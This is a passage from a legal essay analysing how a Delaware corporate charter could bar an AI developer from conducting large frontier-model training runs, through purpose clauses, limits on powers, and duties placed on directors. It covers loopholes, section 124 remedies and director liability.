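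The history of section 122(12), a little-used power to help the government, also suggests that a corporation's purposes limit its powers. Yosifon (2013), in *Corporate Aid of Governmental Authority*, reproduces the 1967 version, which let a corporation do any lawful business to help in a war or national emergency, "notwithstanding the business or purposes set forth in its certificate of incorporation". The drafters would hardly have needed those words otherwise. Ernest Folk, the law professor who proposed the provision, wrote that it would save companies from having to amend their charters. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because Samuel Arsht, the lawyer who reviewed Folk's proposal for the revision committee, thought nobody would seriously doubt that Delaware corporations already had this power. He supported including it partly because it might make the statute look modern.

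The ordinary meaning of ultra vires, a term in section 124's heading, also supports reading the section to cover acts outside a corporation's purpose. A paper posted by the Alberta Law Reform Institute (2023) quotes the legal encyclopaedia *Corpus Juris Secundum*, which gives the term's primary sense as transactions outside the objects for which the corporation was created "and therefore beyond the powers" that the legislature conferred. The Ashbury company's Belgian railway was such a transaction. If section 124 did not cover it, the 1967 legislature would have reformed the ultra vires doctrine but left out its best-known application.

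The most direct Delaware statement is in *McRitchie*. A Meta stockholder argued that the company's directors should have managed it for the benefit of investors who own shares across the whole economy. Laster dismissed the case but explained how a company could choose that arrangement. One way was a narrow purpose clause, which in his view denies the corporation the power to act outside the purpose and makes such acts void. In support, he cited his 2020 decision in *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, where he wrote that a company can create uncertainty about its own power through charter terms that "forbid the corporation from entering into particular lines of business".

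Meta had no such clause, so Laster did not need to decide the point, and another judge could disagree. Under section 124, a compute contract that breached the exclusion would also not simply be "void." Still, the passage shows that at least one experienced judge regards an exclusion from purpose as a limit on power. The passage and the history together make that the better reading, but a drafter should not rely on it alone to secure the ban.

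If a court took the other view, Example Labs' stockholders would probably lose more than its supplier. The company would have had the power to sign, so the supplier would not need section 124 to protect its contract. The supplier might still have to answer an argument that the company's officers lacked authority, because Cox and Hazen also say that a purpose clause impliedly limits what officers and directors may do on the company's behalf. But the stockholders could no longer seek an injunction under section 124, and would have to rely on the charter as a contract or on the directors' duties. The label also matters if the board later wants to repair a forbidden act. According to Simpson Thacher (2020), Delaware's ratification statutes can cure a lack of authorisation but not a lack of corporate power.

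Texas avoids this problem by naming purpose in its statute. The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Ultra Vires Acts* section provides that an act is not made invalid by being "beyond the scope of the purpose or purposes" stated in the company's certificate. It lets shareholders, the corporation and the attorney general raise the point in proceedings much like Delaware's. The same section also covers charter limits on the authority of officers and directors, which Delaware's section does not mention.

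Lawyers for a supplier and a stockholder could draw opposing arguments from the contrast. One could argue that a legislature that wants to cover purposes does so expressly, and the other that Texas only spelled out what ultra vires had always meant. I would not give either argument much weight, because Texas's choice of words is poor evidence of what Delaware's legislators meant in 1967. It would be easier for Example Labs to adopt the purpose draft and the power draft together, so that the result does not depend on section 121(a).

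### Training as a means to something else

Suppose the village choir's charter excludes performing with a piano. The choir could probably still buy a piano to help its singers learn their notes, because that is a means to performing unaccompanied music. An AI developer could make a similar argument if its charter excluded a purpose rather than an act.

If Example Labs' charter excluded "the business of selling access to frontier models", the company could still train a model above the threshold and study it for safety research. It could also use the model internally to write code and design its successor, or train a smaller model on the large model's answers and sell the smaller one. Since the clause allows internal use, it would be nearly useless to someone whose main worry about powerful models is that they might speed up AI research.

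The purpose draft is stronger because it excludes the training run itself. Section 102(a)(3) refers to lawful "acts" as well as "activities", so a charter can exclude a single kind of act whatever the motive for it. The company might still argue that a purpose is a goal and that the run was only a step towards a permitted goal. *McRitchie* gives that argument some support because it defines purpose as "the goal that the corporation seeks to achieve". A drafter can address this argument by stating that the exclusion applies even when the run serves another purpose.

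*Cross v. Midtown Club*, a 1976 Connecticut decision, shows how a judge might decide what a narrow purpose allows when the charter doesn't specify. Lumen Learning's *Ultra Vires Acts* reprints an edited version. The Midtown Club in Stamford existed solely to provide "facilities for the serving of luncheon or other meals to members". It refused to seat a member who brought a woman to lunch, and its board rejected the membership application he submitted for another woman. Neither the charter nor the bylaws excluded women.

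The member relied only on his rights under the charter, the bylaws and the corporation statutes, not on civil rights law. Judge Stapleton found that neither the charter nor the statute expressly gave the club a power to exclude women. Any such power therefore had to be implied, and the Connecticut statute implied only powers "necessary or convenient" to the club's stated purpose. Excluding women was neither, so it was ultra vires, and the member was entitled to a declaration saying so. Stapleton noted that the founders could have organised a lunch club for men only, or adopted a purpose covering any lawful activity, but had done neither.

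Stapleton decided for himself what was convenient and did not defer to the club's directors. A stockholder challenging a training run would want a Delaware judge to do the same. But if Example Labs' sole purpose were AI safety research, with no exclusion, the stockholder would probably still lose. Keeping women out did not help the club serve lunch, whereas a very large model is clearly useful for research on very large models. "Convenient" is a broad word, and a laboratory can describe almost any run as research. *Cross* is also a ruling by a single judge in another state, who called it a case of first impression and took account of the changing status of women.

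Example Labs might want to allow genuine safety research above the threshold. One reason is Anthropic's argument that a developer loses its ability to do such research if it stops training. The exception would be the most important sentence in the charter, so it should say who decides what counts as safety research. It could, for example, require a named outside panel to approve each run before it starts.

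### Government work and subsidiaries

Section 122(12) is another way around the purpose draft. It gives every corporation the power to transact any lawful business that its board finds "to be in aid of governmental authority", and the current version no longer requires a war or an emergency. If the Defense Department asked Example Labs for a model above the threshold, the board could make that finding and argue that the company had the power to train it.

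Yosifon, who calls section 122 "a textual mess", found no reported case interpreting the paragraph. The 1967 version contained words that overrode a company's stated purposes. The current text omits them, which helps a stockholder who wants the exclusion to prevail. Whether a charter can take away a section 122 power is a question about limits on powers. The purpose draft would be safer if it mentioned government work.

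A company can also do the forbidden business through another company, without changing its own purpose clause. Pollman describes how the Pennsylvania Railroad, whose charter confined it to rail transport within the state, persuaded the legislature to charter a holding company with general purposes, then used it to buy lines elsewhere. Example Labs would not need to persuade a legislature, because Section 122 lets it form other corporations. A subsidiary with a one-line purpose clause could conduct the training run under its own charter. A stockholder might argue that the parent was still pursuing an excluded purpose, but that argument would be harder to make than it needs to be.

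A fuller version of the exclusion would read:

> except any Covered Training Run, whether the Corporation conducts, funds or procures it directly or through another entity, and whatever the reason for it, including safety research, internal use and work for a government.

### What financiers add to a purpose clause

Lenders often rely on companies with restricted purposes. A special purpose entity is a company set up to hold particular assets, such as an office building or a pool of car loans, apart from the owner's other business. Its founding document typically confines it to owning and financing those assets. The lender wants to be repaid from those assets and does not want the company to risk bankruptcy by entering another business.

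The lender's lawyers do not rely on the purpose clause alone. They usually limit the company's other borrowing and require it to keep its own accounts and bank balances. They also require at least one independent director or manager, who must consent before the company can file for bankruptcy. They forbid changes to these terms without the lender's agreement while the loan is outstanding. They repeat the restrictions in the loan agreement so that the lender can sue for breach of contract even though it is not a stockholder.

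Even these arrangements do not always protect lenders. In 2009 the shopping-mall owner General Growth Properties took many of its special purpose subsidiaries into bankruptcy with it, shortly after replacing some of their independent managers. Lenders objected, but a New York bankruptcy judge let the cases proceed. An independent director with a veto over covered training runs would be similarly weak if the board or a controlling stockholder could replace her just before a vote.

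A blank-check company raises money from the public to merge with a private business that it has not yet chosen. Although this is its only real task, Delaware blank-check charters commonly use the all-purpose formula and mention the merger as one thing the company may do, which restricts nothing. Some charters from the 2000s went further and automatically narrowed the company's purposes to liquidation if it missed its merger deadline. Their drafters also limited its powers in the same sentence, apparently because they were unwilling to rely on purpose alone.

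The investors' main protection is that the managers do not hold the money, so they cannot spend it on something else. The cash from the share sale goes into a trust account, and the managers can take out very little of it before a merger. Stockholders who dislike the proposed merger can ask for their money back, and if the company finds no merger within a set period, usually about two years, it has to return the cash and wind up. Example Labs' nearest equivalent to that cash is computing capacity. If an outsider controlled enough of it that a covered run could not start without the outsider's consent, the ban would no longer depend on a stockholder finding out in time and going to court.

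## Limiting the corporation's powers

Under the purpose draft, a court would first have to decide whether excluding a business in the charter also removes the company's power to carry it on. The power draft denies that power outright, so the court would not need to decide this. The draft relies on section 102(b)(1) of the Delaware Code, which lets a charter limit the corporation's powers unless the limit is contrary to Delaware law.

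Section 122 seems to override charter limits on the powers it lists. Since August 2024, every Delaware corporation has had those powers, such as making contracts, "whether or not so provided in the certificate of incorporation". A charter that denies a power doesn't provide for it, so on a literal reading Example Labs could sign the compute contract whatever its charter said. The power draft would then contradict the statute and have no effect.

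### The 2024 amendment

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* inserted those words, along with section 122(18), a new paragraph on contracts between a corporation and its stockholders. According to the official synopsis of the bill, *Senate Bill 313* (2024), the new opening words mostly clarify existing law. Under them, a corporation has the section 122 powers when its charter is silent, but it can limit these "default powers" in its charter under section 102(b)(1).

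The synopsis includes an example very close to the power draft. A company that doesn't want to use section 122(18) could state in its charter that it "lacks the power and authority" to make all or certain types of the contracts that paragraph allows. The limit has to be explicit. A charter that merely repeats the usual rule that the board manages the company would leave section 122(18) in force.

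The synopsis of the 2024 Act is evidence of what the Act's words mean, but legislators do not enact a synopsis, and Delaware's session laws print the Act without it. A judge who found the words clear could disregard it. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court relied mainly on the text of the statute and cited the synopsis of a 2015 bill as further support. A synopsis should count for more with section 122, because "whether or not so provided" has two plausible meanings and the synopsis gives one of them.

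The statute's text also supports the synopsis. Section 122 covers contracts, property, borrowing and the conduct of business. If no charter could limit those powers, very few corporate powers would be left for a charter to limit under section 102(b)(1). In *Salzberg*, the court refused to read one section of the statute as implicitly limiting another unless the two were irreconcilable. The court also thought it significant that the legislature had not amended section 102(b)(1) in 2015, and the legislature did not amend it in 2024 either. A supplier could still argue for the literal reading, but would probably lose.

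### When a charter provision is contrary to law

The test for whether a provision is "contrary to the laws of this State" comes from a dispute over a hotel company's merger. Hilton owned nearly five-sixths of Mayflower, the company that ran the Mayflower Hotel in Washington, and wanted to merge Mayflower into Hilton. Mayflower needed five directors for a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid board meeting. Six attended, but minority stockholders argued that four of them could not count because they had ties to Hilton. Mayflower's charter allowed the company to count them, but the stockholders replied that this provision broke a rule Delaware judges had laid down in an earlier case.

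Southerland (1952) upheld the charter provision in *Sterling v. Mayflower Hotel Corp*. He wrote that a charter may depart from judge-made rules as long as it does not "transgress a statutory enactment" or conflict with a public policy that the corporation statute implies or the common law has settled. He declined to define public policy, whose limits he called "ill-defined and changing".

Strine (2004), in *Jones Apparel Group, Inc., and MSC Acquisition Corp., v. Maxwell Shoe Company*, applied this test to a power that a statute expressly grants, which is closer to Example Labs' problem. Jones, a clothing company, offered $20 a share for Maxwell and asked Maxwell's stockholders to remove the board by written consent. The record date determines which stockholders can take part. Section 213(b) provided that the board "may fix a record date", but Maxwell's charter set the date automatically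 as the day the first signed consent arrived. The board chose 25 March anyway. Strine held that the charter had validly taken the choice away from the board, so the record date was 21 April, when Jones delivered a consent.

Example Labs' supplier might try an argument that Maxwell lost. Section 394 makes the whole corporation statute part of every charter, and Maxwell argued that its own charter therefore contained the board's power to set the date. Strine answered that section 394 fills gaps and does not put a default rule back into a charter whose drafters chose a different one. By the same reasoning, section 394 would not put the power to contract for a covered training run back into Example Labs' charter.

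The other argument was that section 213(b) lacked the phrase "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation", which appears in many sections of the DGCL. FindLaw's *Jones Apparel* (2008), an article by two Wilmington lawyers, reports that lawyers had generally advised companies to limit a statutory power only where a phrase like that appeared. Strine thought the phrase was there to make clear that a company could change the rule in its charter but not in its bylaws. Section 122 has a similar phrase in its first paragraph, which gives a corporation perpetual existence unless its charter sets a limited period, but has none in its paragraph on contracts. After the *Jones Apparel* decision, that omission should not matter.

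The power draft would also have to satisfy public policy. Strine doubted that a charter could abolish the annual meeting or restrict stockholders' right to inspect corporate books. He was also wary of charters that took away the board's power to approve a merger, though he did not decide that point. In a later case, described in Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court held that stockholders could waive their right to have a judge value their shares, but that some "fundamental features of a corporation" cannot be waived. The power to train a very large model is unlikely to be one of them, since almost no Delaware company uses it. The draft also leaves stockholders' votes and directors' duty of loyalty unchanged.

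Under Southerland's test, a public policy must be settled in the common law or implicit in the corporation statute. Government support for an industry, such as wanting the country to lead in AI, is neither, so it would be difficult to use it to argue that public policy favours frontier training.

A supplier might also object that a charter can govern only a company's internal relationships, not its dealings with outsiders. Laster (2018) took roughly that view in *Sciabacucchi v. Salzberg*. He struck down provisions in the charters of Blue Apron, Roku and Stitch Fix that required anyone suing under the Securities Act of 1933, a federal law on selling shares to the public, to sue in federal court. He reasoned that the claims came from federal law and did not depend on the companies' internal structure. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in 2020. It read section 102(b)(1) broadly and found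 such claims internal enough for a charter to govern, because they involved the board's conduct and its disclosures to stockholders.

However, the justices accepted that a claim on a commercial contract is external, so Example Labs probably could not use its charter to dictate where its supplier may sue. The power draft limits what Example Labs can do, not where the supplier may sue, and section 124 determines how that limit affects the supplier.

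Under *Salzberg*, the clause is also hard to challenge before anyone has applied it, because the challenger must show that it "cannot operate lawfully or equitably under any circumstances". A narrower challenge could succeed later, for example from a supplier whose contract predates the ban. None of these three cases involved a ban on a line of business, and *Jones Apparel* was about the board's power rather than the corporation's. But section 102(b)(1) lists the corporation's powers first, and together with the synopsis that makes the power draft very likely valid.

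### Powers that Delaware itself withholds

The Delaware legislature also denies corporations some powers directly, and no charter can restore the banking powers that section 126 of the Delaware Code withholds. Section 125 allows a corporation to award academic degrees, but only if its charter provides for it and the state's Department of Education approves the charter before the company files it. The department must be satisfied that the company is a genuine college, or intends in good faith to become one, and will have the staff and money it needs.

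Training a model changes nobody's legal position, so it is not the exercise of a power in Hohfeld's sense. But the Delaware legislature uses the word more loosely in these sections. Section 125 treats conducting a trade school as a power, even though most of what a trade school does is teach, which changes nobody's legal position either. A Delaware judge should therefore have little trouble understanding a clause that denies the corporation the power to conduct a covered training run.

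Section 125 is also a useful model for a ban with an exception. Example Labs could deny itself the power to conduct a covered run unless a named outside body had approved it, as section 102(d) allows. It would need a decision on each run, whereas under section 125 the education department gives its approval once, before the charter takes effect. The second paragraph of section 126 states that companies formed to lend money or deal in notes are not engaging in banking. Example Labs could similarly list activities its ban does not cover, such as testing other companies' models.

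These statutory limits differ from a charter ban mainly in enforcement. The state can refuse to file a charter for a company that calls itself a bank, and banks have their own regulator, but the filing office will not check how many operations Example Labs used in its last training run. Example Labs can also remove the ban by amending its own charter, which it cannot do with a limit in section 126. If the legislature added covered training runs to that section, the ban would bind every Delaware corporation, though a developer could avoid it by incorporating elsewhere.

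### Training through a subsidiary

Suppose Example Labs forms a wholly owned subsidiary, gives it money and engineers, and has it sign the compute contract. Example Labs itself has neither conducted a covered training run nor contracted for one, so the original wording of the power draft arguably allows this.

Section 122(10) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a corporation be "an incorporator, promoter or manager of other corporations of any type or kind", and Section 123 lets it own and vote shares in another company. Neither section requires the other company to stay within businesses that the parent could carry on itself.

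Section 122(11) contains such a limit, but it may not reach a subsidiary. It lets a corporation join with others in a company, partnership or joint venture, or in any transaction or project that it "would have power to conduct by itself". The limit most naturally applies only to transactions and projects, because a company can conduct those but doesn't normally "conduct" a corporation. A stockholder could reply that it would be strange if participants could avoid the limit by registering their venture as a company. Even if that reply succeeded, Example Labs would not be participating "with others", because it would own the whole subsidiary.

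The limit is more useful against a looser collaboration. If Example Labs and another developer pooled their chips for one covered run without forming a company, section 122(11) would not authorise Example Labs to take part, because it would have no power to conduct the run alone. Example Labs might rely instead on its general power under section 122(13) to make contracts, so the charter should still expressly forbid joint runs.

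Section 122(13) creates another gap. A supplier would be unlikely to sell $10 billion of computing capacity to a new subsidiary without a guarantee, a promise by the parent to pay if the subsidiary does not. The statute treats a guarantee for a wholly owned subsidiary's business as necessary or convenient to the parent's own business. Example Labs' lawyers could argue that the guarantee was a contract to pay a debt, not to conduct a training run. If that argument succeeded, the parent would bear the full financial risk of a run that its charter was supposed to prevent.

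A charter can restrict all of these powers. The synopsis confirms this for the powers in section 122, but not for those in section 123. The section 123 powers can be restricted under *Jones Apparel*. Section 123 provides only that a corporation "may" own and vote shares, and Strine held in that case that a charter could take away a power that a statute granted in the same way.

Example Labs could deny itself the power to control any entity whose governing document lacks the ban. A subsidiary with an unrestricted charter would then be a violation from the day it was formed, before it bought any chips. But copying the ban into the subsidiary's charter is not enough. Only a stockholder of the company that is acting can bring the first proceeding in section 124, and the subsidiary's only stockholder is Example Labs. The parent's powers must also be limited so that its own stockholders can sue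 to stop it from funding or guaranteeing the subsidiary's training run. A limit on the parent also helps when the subsidiary is foreign, since Delaware law would not govern the effect of a ban in the subsidiary's charter.

The clause cannot bind a parent or sister company in the same way. If the founders create a holding company that owns both Example Labs and a second subsidiary, Example Labs' charter binds neither the holding company nor the second subsidiary. The charter can only stop Example Labs from giving the second subsidiary money, chips or technology. Example Labs' engineers could still resign and go to work for the second subsidiary.

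### Paying, renting and licensing

Example Labs might instead pay an independent developer to train a model for it. The original power draft covers this fairly well because it denies the power to enter into "any contract for" a covered training run. An investment is harder to classify. Example Labs could buy newly issued shares in the developer, which would spend the money on training and later give Example Labs cheap access to the model. The investment agreement might never mention a training run. The word "fund" would cover the investment if the money was meant for the run, but a stockholder would have to prove that purpose.

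Example Labs could also rent its spare chips to someone else for a covered run. Section 122(4) lets it lease its property, and a lease of chips is not obviously a contract "for" a run if the lessee decides how to use them. This gap matters more if Example Labs has already signed its compute contract and needs to recover some of the money. The clause should therefore deny the company the power to supply computing capacity for a covered run.

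Licensing is the most difficult case. Suppose Example Labs licenses its training methods to another developer, which uses them a year later in a covered run. If Example Labs' power to grant the licence depended on that later use, neither side would know when they signed whether it had that power. A broad ban on "assisting" covered runs would have the same defect, and might also stop Example Labs from publishing a safety paper that a competitor could use.

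A better approach is for the charter to deny the company the power to license training methods except under an agreement that forbids covered runs. Anyone can then check the agreement on the day of signing. If the licensee breaks its promise, Example Labs has a contract claim, and the licence itself was still within its powers. The company would lose some customers this way. If it only wants to avoid building such models itself, it can leave licensing out of the ban.

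### A longer power draft

A version of the power draft that deals with these cases might read:

> The Corporation shall have no power, directly or through another entity, alone or with others, to conduct, procure, fund or guarantee a Covered Training Run, to supply computing capacity for one, or to contract to do any of these things. It shall have no power to use, sell or disclose a model from a run that it has supported in any of these ways. It shall have no power to control an entity whose governing document lacks this Article, or to license its training methods except on terms that forbid Covered Training Runs. These limits apply despite sections 122 and 123 of the General Corporation Law, including the power to act in aid of governmental authority.

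The second sentence adopts the earlier idea of forbidding the company to use a model after a banned run, but only for runs that Example Labs supported. Without that limit, Example Labs' programmers would have no right to use a competitor's large model to write code, because the example charter defines a covered training run by its size, whoever conducts it. The last sentence removes the power in section 122(12) to do business in aid of government. Like the other powers in section 122, this is a default that a charter can remove. Naming it prevents the board from arguing that the general words were not meant to cover government work.

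Example Labs might also borrow the phrase "power and authority" from the synopsis. Strictly, authority belongs to the people who act for a company, so a separate sentence denying officers and agents any authority to arrange a covered run would be clearer. Denying that authority would affect outsiders, because in *SEPTA v. Volgenau* Noble read section 124 as leaving open arguments about an individual's authority. A drafter who wants to protect suppliers would leave the denial out.

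Some of this wording also works in the purpose draft. The fuller version of that draft already excludes runs that the company funds or procures through another entity, and the exclusion could also cover guarantees and computing capacity. The sentence on controlled entities and licences fits less well there and should go in a separate limit on powers, because it restricts particular legal acts rather than a business. Section 123 also gives "any corporation" the power to own shares without mentioning its purposes, so if Example Labs relied on the purpose draft alone, its board could argue that the company still had the power to own a subsidiary that trains.

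Like the original power draft, the duty draft does not mention subsidiaries. It requires directors to prevent only "the Corporation" from conducting a covered run. Adding "or any entity it controls" would fix that. The directors would then have to use Example Labs' votes to replace the board of any subsidiary that planned a covered run. The duty draft can also deal with licensing more flexibly, because a duty can depend on what a director knows. It could forbid directors to approve a licence if they know the licensee intends a covered run, without requiring special terms in every other licence. The reference to sections 122 and 123 would add nothing to the duty draft, which does not change the corporation's powers.

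## Forbidding the directors to approve training

The duty draft leaves Example Labs with all its powers and places the ban on the directors, who decide how to use them. Its first half reads "The directors shall not approve a Covered Training Run". A lawyer could read those words in two ways, and the choice of reading affects both the directors and the supplier.

### No authority, or no permission

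On one reading, the clause takes away the board's authority to approve the training run, so a vote in favour would have no effect inside the company. On the other, the board keeps that authority and its vote commits the company, but the directors who voted yes have breached a duty. In Hohfeld's terms, the board is under a disability on the first reading and a duty on the second.

A Delaware charter can limit the directors' powers under section 102(b)(1), and it can give some of the board's functions to somebody else under section 141(a). Example Labs could therefore move the decision about covered runs to an outside safety panel, or leave nobody with authority to make it. Section 102(b)(7) treats people who exercise a board's powers under such a charter clause as directors for the purposes of exculpation, so the panel's members could have the same protection from damages as directors, with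 the same exceptions.

A judge might well read "shall not approve" as a limit on authority, even though the clause doesn't use that word. Laster (2022), in *Garfield v. Allen*, considered a pay plan approved by the stockholders of ODP, the owner of Office Depot. The plan capped the performance shares one person could receive in a year at 3.5 million. In 2020 a board committee gave the chief executive two awards that could together reach 4,733,840 shares. The plan only stated a maximum, but Laster treated it as a limit on the committee's authority. He also listed rescinding the awards among the possible remedies.

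Rescission was a fairly natural remedy at ODP because the chief executive owed duties to the company himself. A computing supplier is an outsider, and would answer that it had relied on the officer who signed. To get the first reading, Example Labs could write:

> The board of directors has no authority to approve a Covered Training Run, and no officer or agent has authority to arrange one.

To get the second, it could keep the duty draft and add a sentence:

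> This Article imposes duties on the directors and does not limit anyone's authority to bind the Corporation.

If the charter removes the directors' authority to approve training, opponents of a run have a basis for challenging the compute contract itself. Suppliers will more readily accept a charter that only imposes a duty not to approve training. Directors who knowingly ignore either provision are in much the same position, because deliberately acting without authority is also a breach of duty.

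### Why section 124 matters less here

Neither version of the clause says that Example Labs lacks capacity or power, so, on Noble's reasoning in *SEPTA v. Volgenau*, section 124 should not stop a claim against the directors.

Even if another judge read the section to cover every charter violation, stockholders could still sue the directors on the company's behalf through the second proceeding. That reading would bar only direct suits for damages, and Noble explained in a footnote why stockholders could seldom bring those anyway.

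Noble wrote that if a director causes a forbidden act in the course of the company's ordinary business, the harm will likely fall on the company, so the claim will be derivative. He thought direct claims would matter mainly when a company was being sold, and only if its charter protected stockholders more than the common law did. A training run is part of Example Labs' ordinary business, so by Noble's reasoning a claim over one would likely be derivative.

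Stockholders have some support for suing directly on the charter as a contract. In *Garfield*, Laster quoted his own 2014 decision in *Allen v. El Paso*, which said that stockholders have a right to insist that directors stay within their authority and can assert it "without first seeking permission from the board". In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court left open a similar question about pay plans, but remarked that directors "arguably have no discretion to violate" a plan that they can't amend without the stockholders. Most charter terms also fit that description. But in 2016, in a different case about El Paso, the court held that investors had only a derivative claim when their partnership overpaid for assets in breach of the partnership agreement. A stockholder who wants a declaration or an order therefore has a reasonable argument for suing Example Labs directly, but should expect to sue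 derivatively to make the directors repay the cost of a training run.

A clear violation helps a derivative plaintiff show that asking the board to sue first would be futile. Laster reviewed a line of cases in which directors broke a plain limit and judges inferred that they had done so knowingly. The inference covers only the directors who approved the act. If a three-person committee of a nine-person board approved a training run, the plaintiff would need a reason to doubt at least two more directors, because Delaware law requires doubt about at least half the board.

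### From a known duty to personal liability

If Example Labs' charter contains the usual exculpation clause, a plaintiff seeking damages from its directors must show something worse than carelessness. The leading authority on what conduct meets that standard comes from litigation involving Disney.

Michael Eisner, Disney's chief executive, recruited his friend Michael Ovitz as president in 1995. Ovitz left after about 14 months with severance worth roughly $130 million. Stockholders sued the directors for hiring him on those terms and then letting him collect the severance. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*. Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation* notes that Disney had an exculpation clause but that the court first found the directors had met even the ordinary standard of care.

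The decision is useful to Example Labs' stockholders because of what the court wrote about bad faith. According to LexPlug's *In Re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*, bad faith requires more than gross negligence, and an intentional dereliction of duty or a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities qualifies. One of the court's examples was a director who knows he has a duty to act and deliberately does nothing. The duty draft is meant to create a duty that every director knows about.

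Suppose the engineers give the board an estimate of 4 × 10^26 operations for a proposed training run, four times the charter's threshold. The general counsel reads the directors the clause that forbids them to approve such a run, but they approve it because a rival is ahead. Knowingly breaking this duty is bad faith under *Disney*. In *Stone v. Ritter*, decided later in 2006, the Delaware Supreme Court made good faith part of the duty of loyalty, so the vote is also disloyal, even if no director profited from it.

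The exculpation clause therefore cannot protect these directors, because section 102(b)(7) does not allow exculpation for disloyalty or bad faith. The plaintiff doesn't need to rely on the separate exception for a knowing violation of law, which may not cover violations of a company's own charter. The board can't fix this by adopting a more generous clause in April, because the Delaware Code doesn't allow a clause to cover acts that occurred before it took effect.

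An honest belief that the run was good for the company, or even for safety, might not excuse the directors. In another footnote in *SEPTA*, Noble left open whether directors who make a company violate its charter breach the duty of care or the duty of loyalty, but wrote that the decision "would appear analogous" to making the company act illegally, which courts usually treat as disloyal. In a 2011 ruling on the coal company Massey Energy, Strine wrote that a director cannot be loyal to a corporation by knowingly having it break the law for profit.

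Noble's comparison with illegality seems right, because a director who overrides the charter substitutes his own judgment on a question that the stockholders kept from him. Directors are not disloyal when they approve a deliberate breach of an ordinary contract, for instance because paying damages costs less than performing, and a director could argue that a charter is a contract too. But the other party to a supply contract is an outsider, whereas the charter sets the terms on which stockholders let the directors run the company. Noble did not need to decide the point, and no later ruling in the case depended on it.

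The duty draft should also mention officers. The present wording binds only directors, so a chief executive who starts a covered run without telling the board does not breach it. Once a duty applies to them, officers are more exposed to liability than directors, because a charter cannot exculpate them from the corporation's own claims. An officer who was grossly negligent about the operation count could owe damages where a director would not.

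### Misreading the clause

ODP's directors said they had read their plan differently. Garfield, a stockholder, wrote to the company in March 2021 to ask it to reduce the awards. The company refused in April, explaining that the board had adopted a policy of measuring awards by their "target" size, which put the chief executive under the cap. The company relied on the committee's authority under the plan to interpret its terms.

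Laster held that directors may use such authority to resolve a real ambiguity but not to change plain words, and a cap on the "maximum number of shares" was plain. He refused to dismiss the case, but at that stage he had to accept Garfield's allegations as true. The decision therefore shows what a complaint needs to contain. The directors could still have tried to prove at trial that they acted in good faith.

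Example Labs' board could invent a policy of the same kind. After a complaint, it might decide that only "successful" operations count, leaving out those the chips repeated after a hardware fault. But the draft forbids any run that "uses more than 10^26 operations", and the run still used the repeated operations. It is harder to say whether the board could split one large run into four smaller ones, each starting from the model that the last one produced. The draft does not define where a run begins and ends, so directors could sincerely believe either that this is one run or that it is four.

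Directors who make a sincere mistake will usually not owe damages. At worst they were grossly negligent, and exculpation covers that. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, so a law firm's written opinion that the four runs are separate would help them greatly. SRA's directors escaped liability in much the same way. The stockholder could still ask a judge to declare what the clause means and to stop the next run, because neither request depends on the directors' state of mind.

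Better drafting can make sincere mistakes less likely. The charter could say that runs building on the same model count together toward the threshold. It could also require a signed estimate before any run above half the threshold, and an outside opinion whenever the estimate is close to the full threshold. A director who skips one of these steps has ignored an instruction that is much harder to misread than the threshold itself.

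After a letter to the board, directors may also no longer be able to say that a violation is a mistake. Garfield sued all of ODP's directors, including those who had not approved the awards, for doing nothing after he wrote to them. Laster allowed this new kind of claim "with admitted trepidation". He worried that stockholders could use letters to revive old complaints, or to create a claim against new directors who inherited the problem, but he thought that consciously ignoring a clear violation was equivalent to committing it. The ODP cap applied only on the day of the award, so the directors' duty to respond came from fiduciary law rather than the plan. The duty draft goes further, because it requires directors to "take all reasonable steps to prevent" a covered run. A stockholder who discovers a run on its twentieth day could write to every director and point to a charter duty that each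 of them still has time to perform.

A duty to take "all reasonable steps" is demanding, but exculpation makes it much weaker in a suit for damages. Without the clause, directors' responsibility for what employees do follows the *Caremark* standard, named after a 1996 decision and confirmed by the Delaware Supreme Court in *Stone*. That standard requires proof that directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems, or consciously failed to watch the one they had. The directors in *Stone* oversaw a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions, and they won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system. If Example Labs' directors have a weak system for counting operations and an engineer gets around it, the directors may have fallen short of "all reasonable steps", but they would not owe damages unless they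 had also acted in bad faith. A court could still order them to build a better system.

### A forbidden run that makes money

Suppose the training run uses $2 billion of computing capacity and the model earns $6 billion. The stockholder who has proved bad faith must still prove a loss, and the directors will say that they made the company $4 billion richer. The harm the ban was meant to prevent, such as a more dangerous model in the world, falls mostly on people outside the company, and a derivative suit compensates only the company.

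The stockholder could argue that the company should recover the $2 billion regardless of what the model earned, because directors should not be able to use the proceeds of a forbidden act to offset its cost. That argument has some moral force, but damages normally measure how much worse off the plaintiff is, and a judge may be unwilling to award $2 billion to a company that made a net profit from the training.

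A claim for the costs of dealing with the violation is safer. In his footnote on illegality, Noble quoted *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), in which a man who had consciously made his company break the law had to pay what it spent on "investigating and rectifying" the misconduct. For Example Labs, those costs might include auditing its computing logs, securing or deleting the model, and paying any fee for leaving the rest of the compute contract if the charter required that. The total could be large for an individual, though small compared with $6 billion.

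A judge can also make a disloyal director give up a personal gain, even when the company lost nothing. A bonus for finishing the training run would be an obvious target. A rise in the value of the director's shares is a less obvious one, because every other stockholder gained in the same way. Garfield brought a similar claim, for unjust enrichment, against ODP's chief executive, and Laster let it proceed. On the contract claim, Laster noted that a court can award nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a breach without a proven loss.

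Example Labs could avoid much of this argument by agreeing on the consequence in advance. Each director and senior officer could sign a contract agreeing to forfeit unvested shares if they approve a covered run, so nobody would have to work out whether the company had lost money. They would also find it hard to recover the loss from the company or its insurer. Section 145 of the DGCL prevents a company from reimbursing a director who acted in bad faith, and liability insurance commonly excludes deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it in a final ruling.

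### A duty under the other two drafts

The purpose draft and the power draft do not mention directors, but directors who knowingly broke either one would probably be liable too. SRA's equal-payment clause did not mention directors' duties either, and Noble still let the claim against the directors go ahead. If the charter says that Example Labs has no power to conduct a covered run, a director who votes for one is deliberately making the company exceed its powers. The second proceeding under Section 124 lets the company recover from directors for this, which implies that they can be liable.

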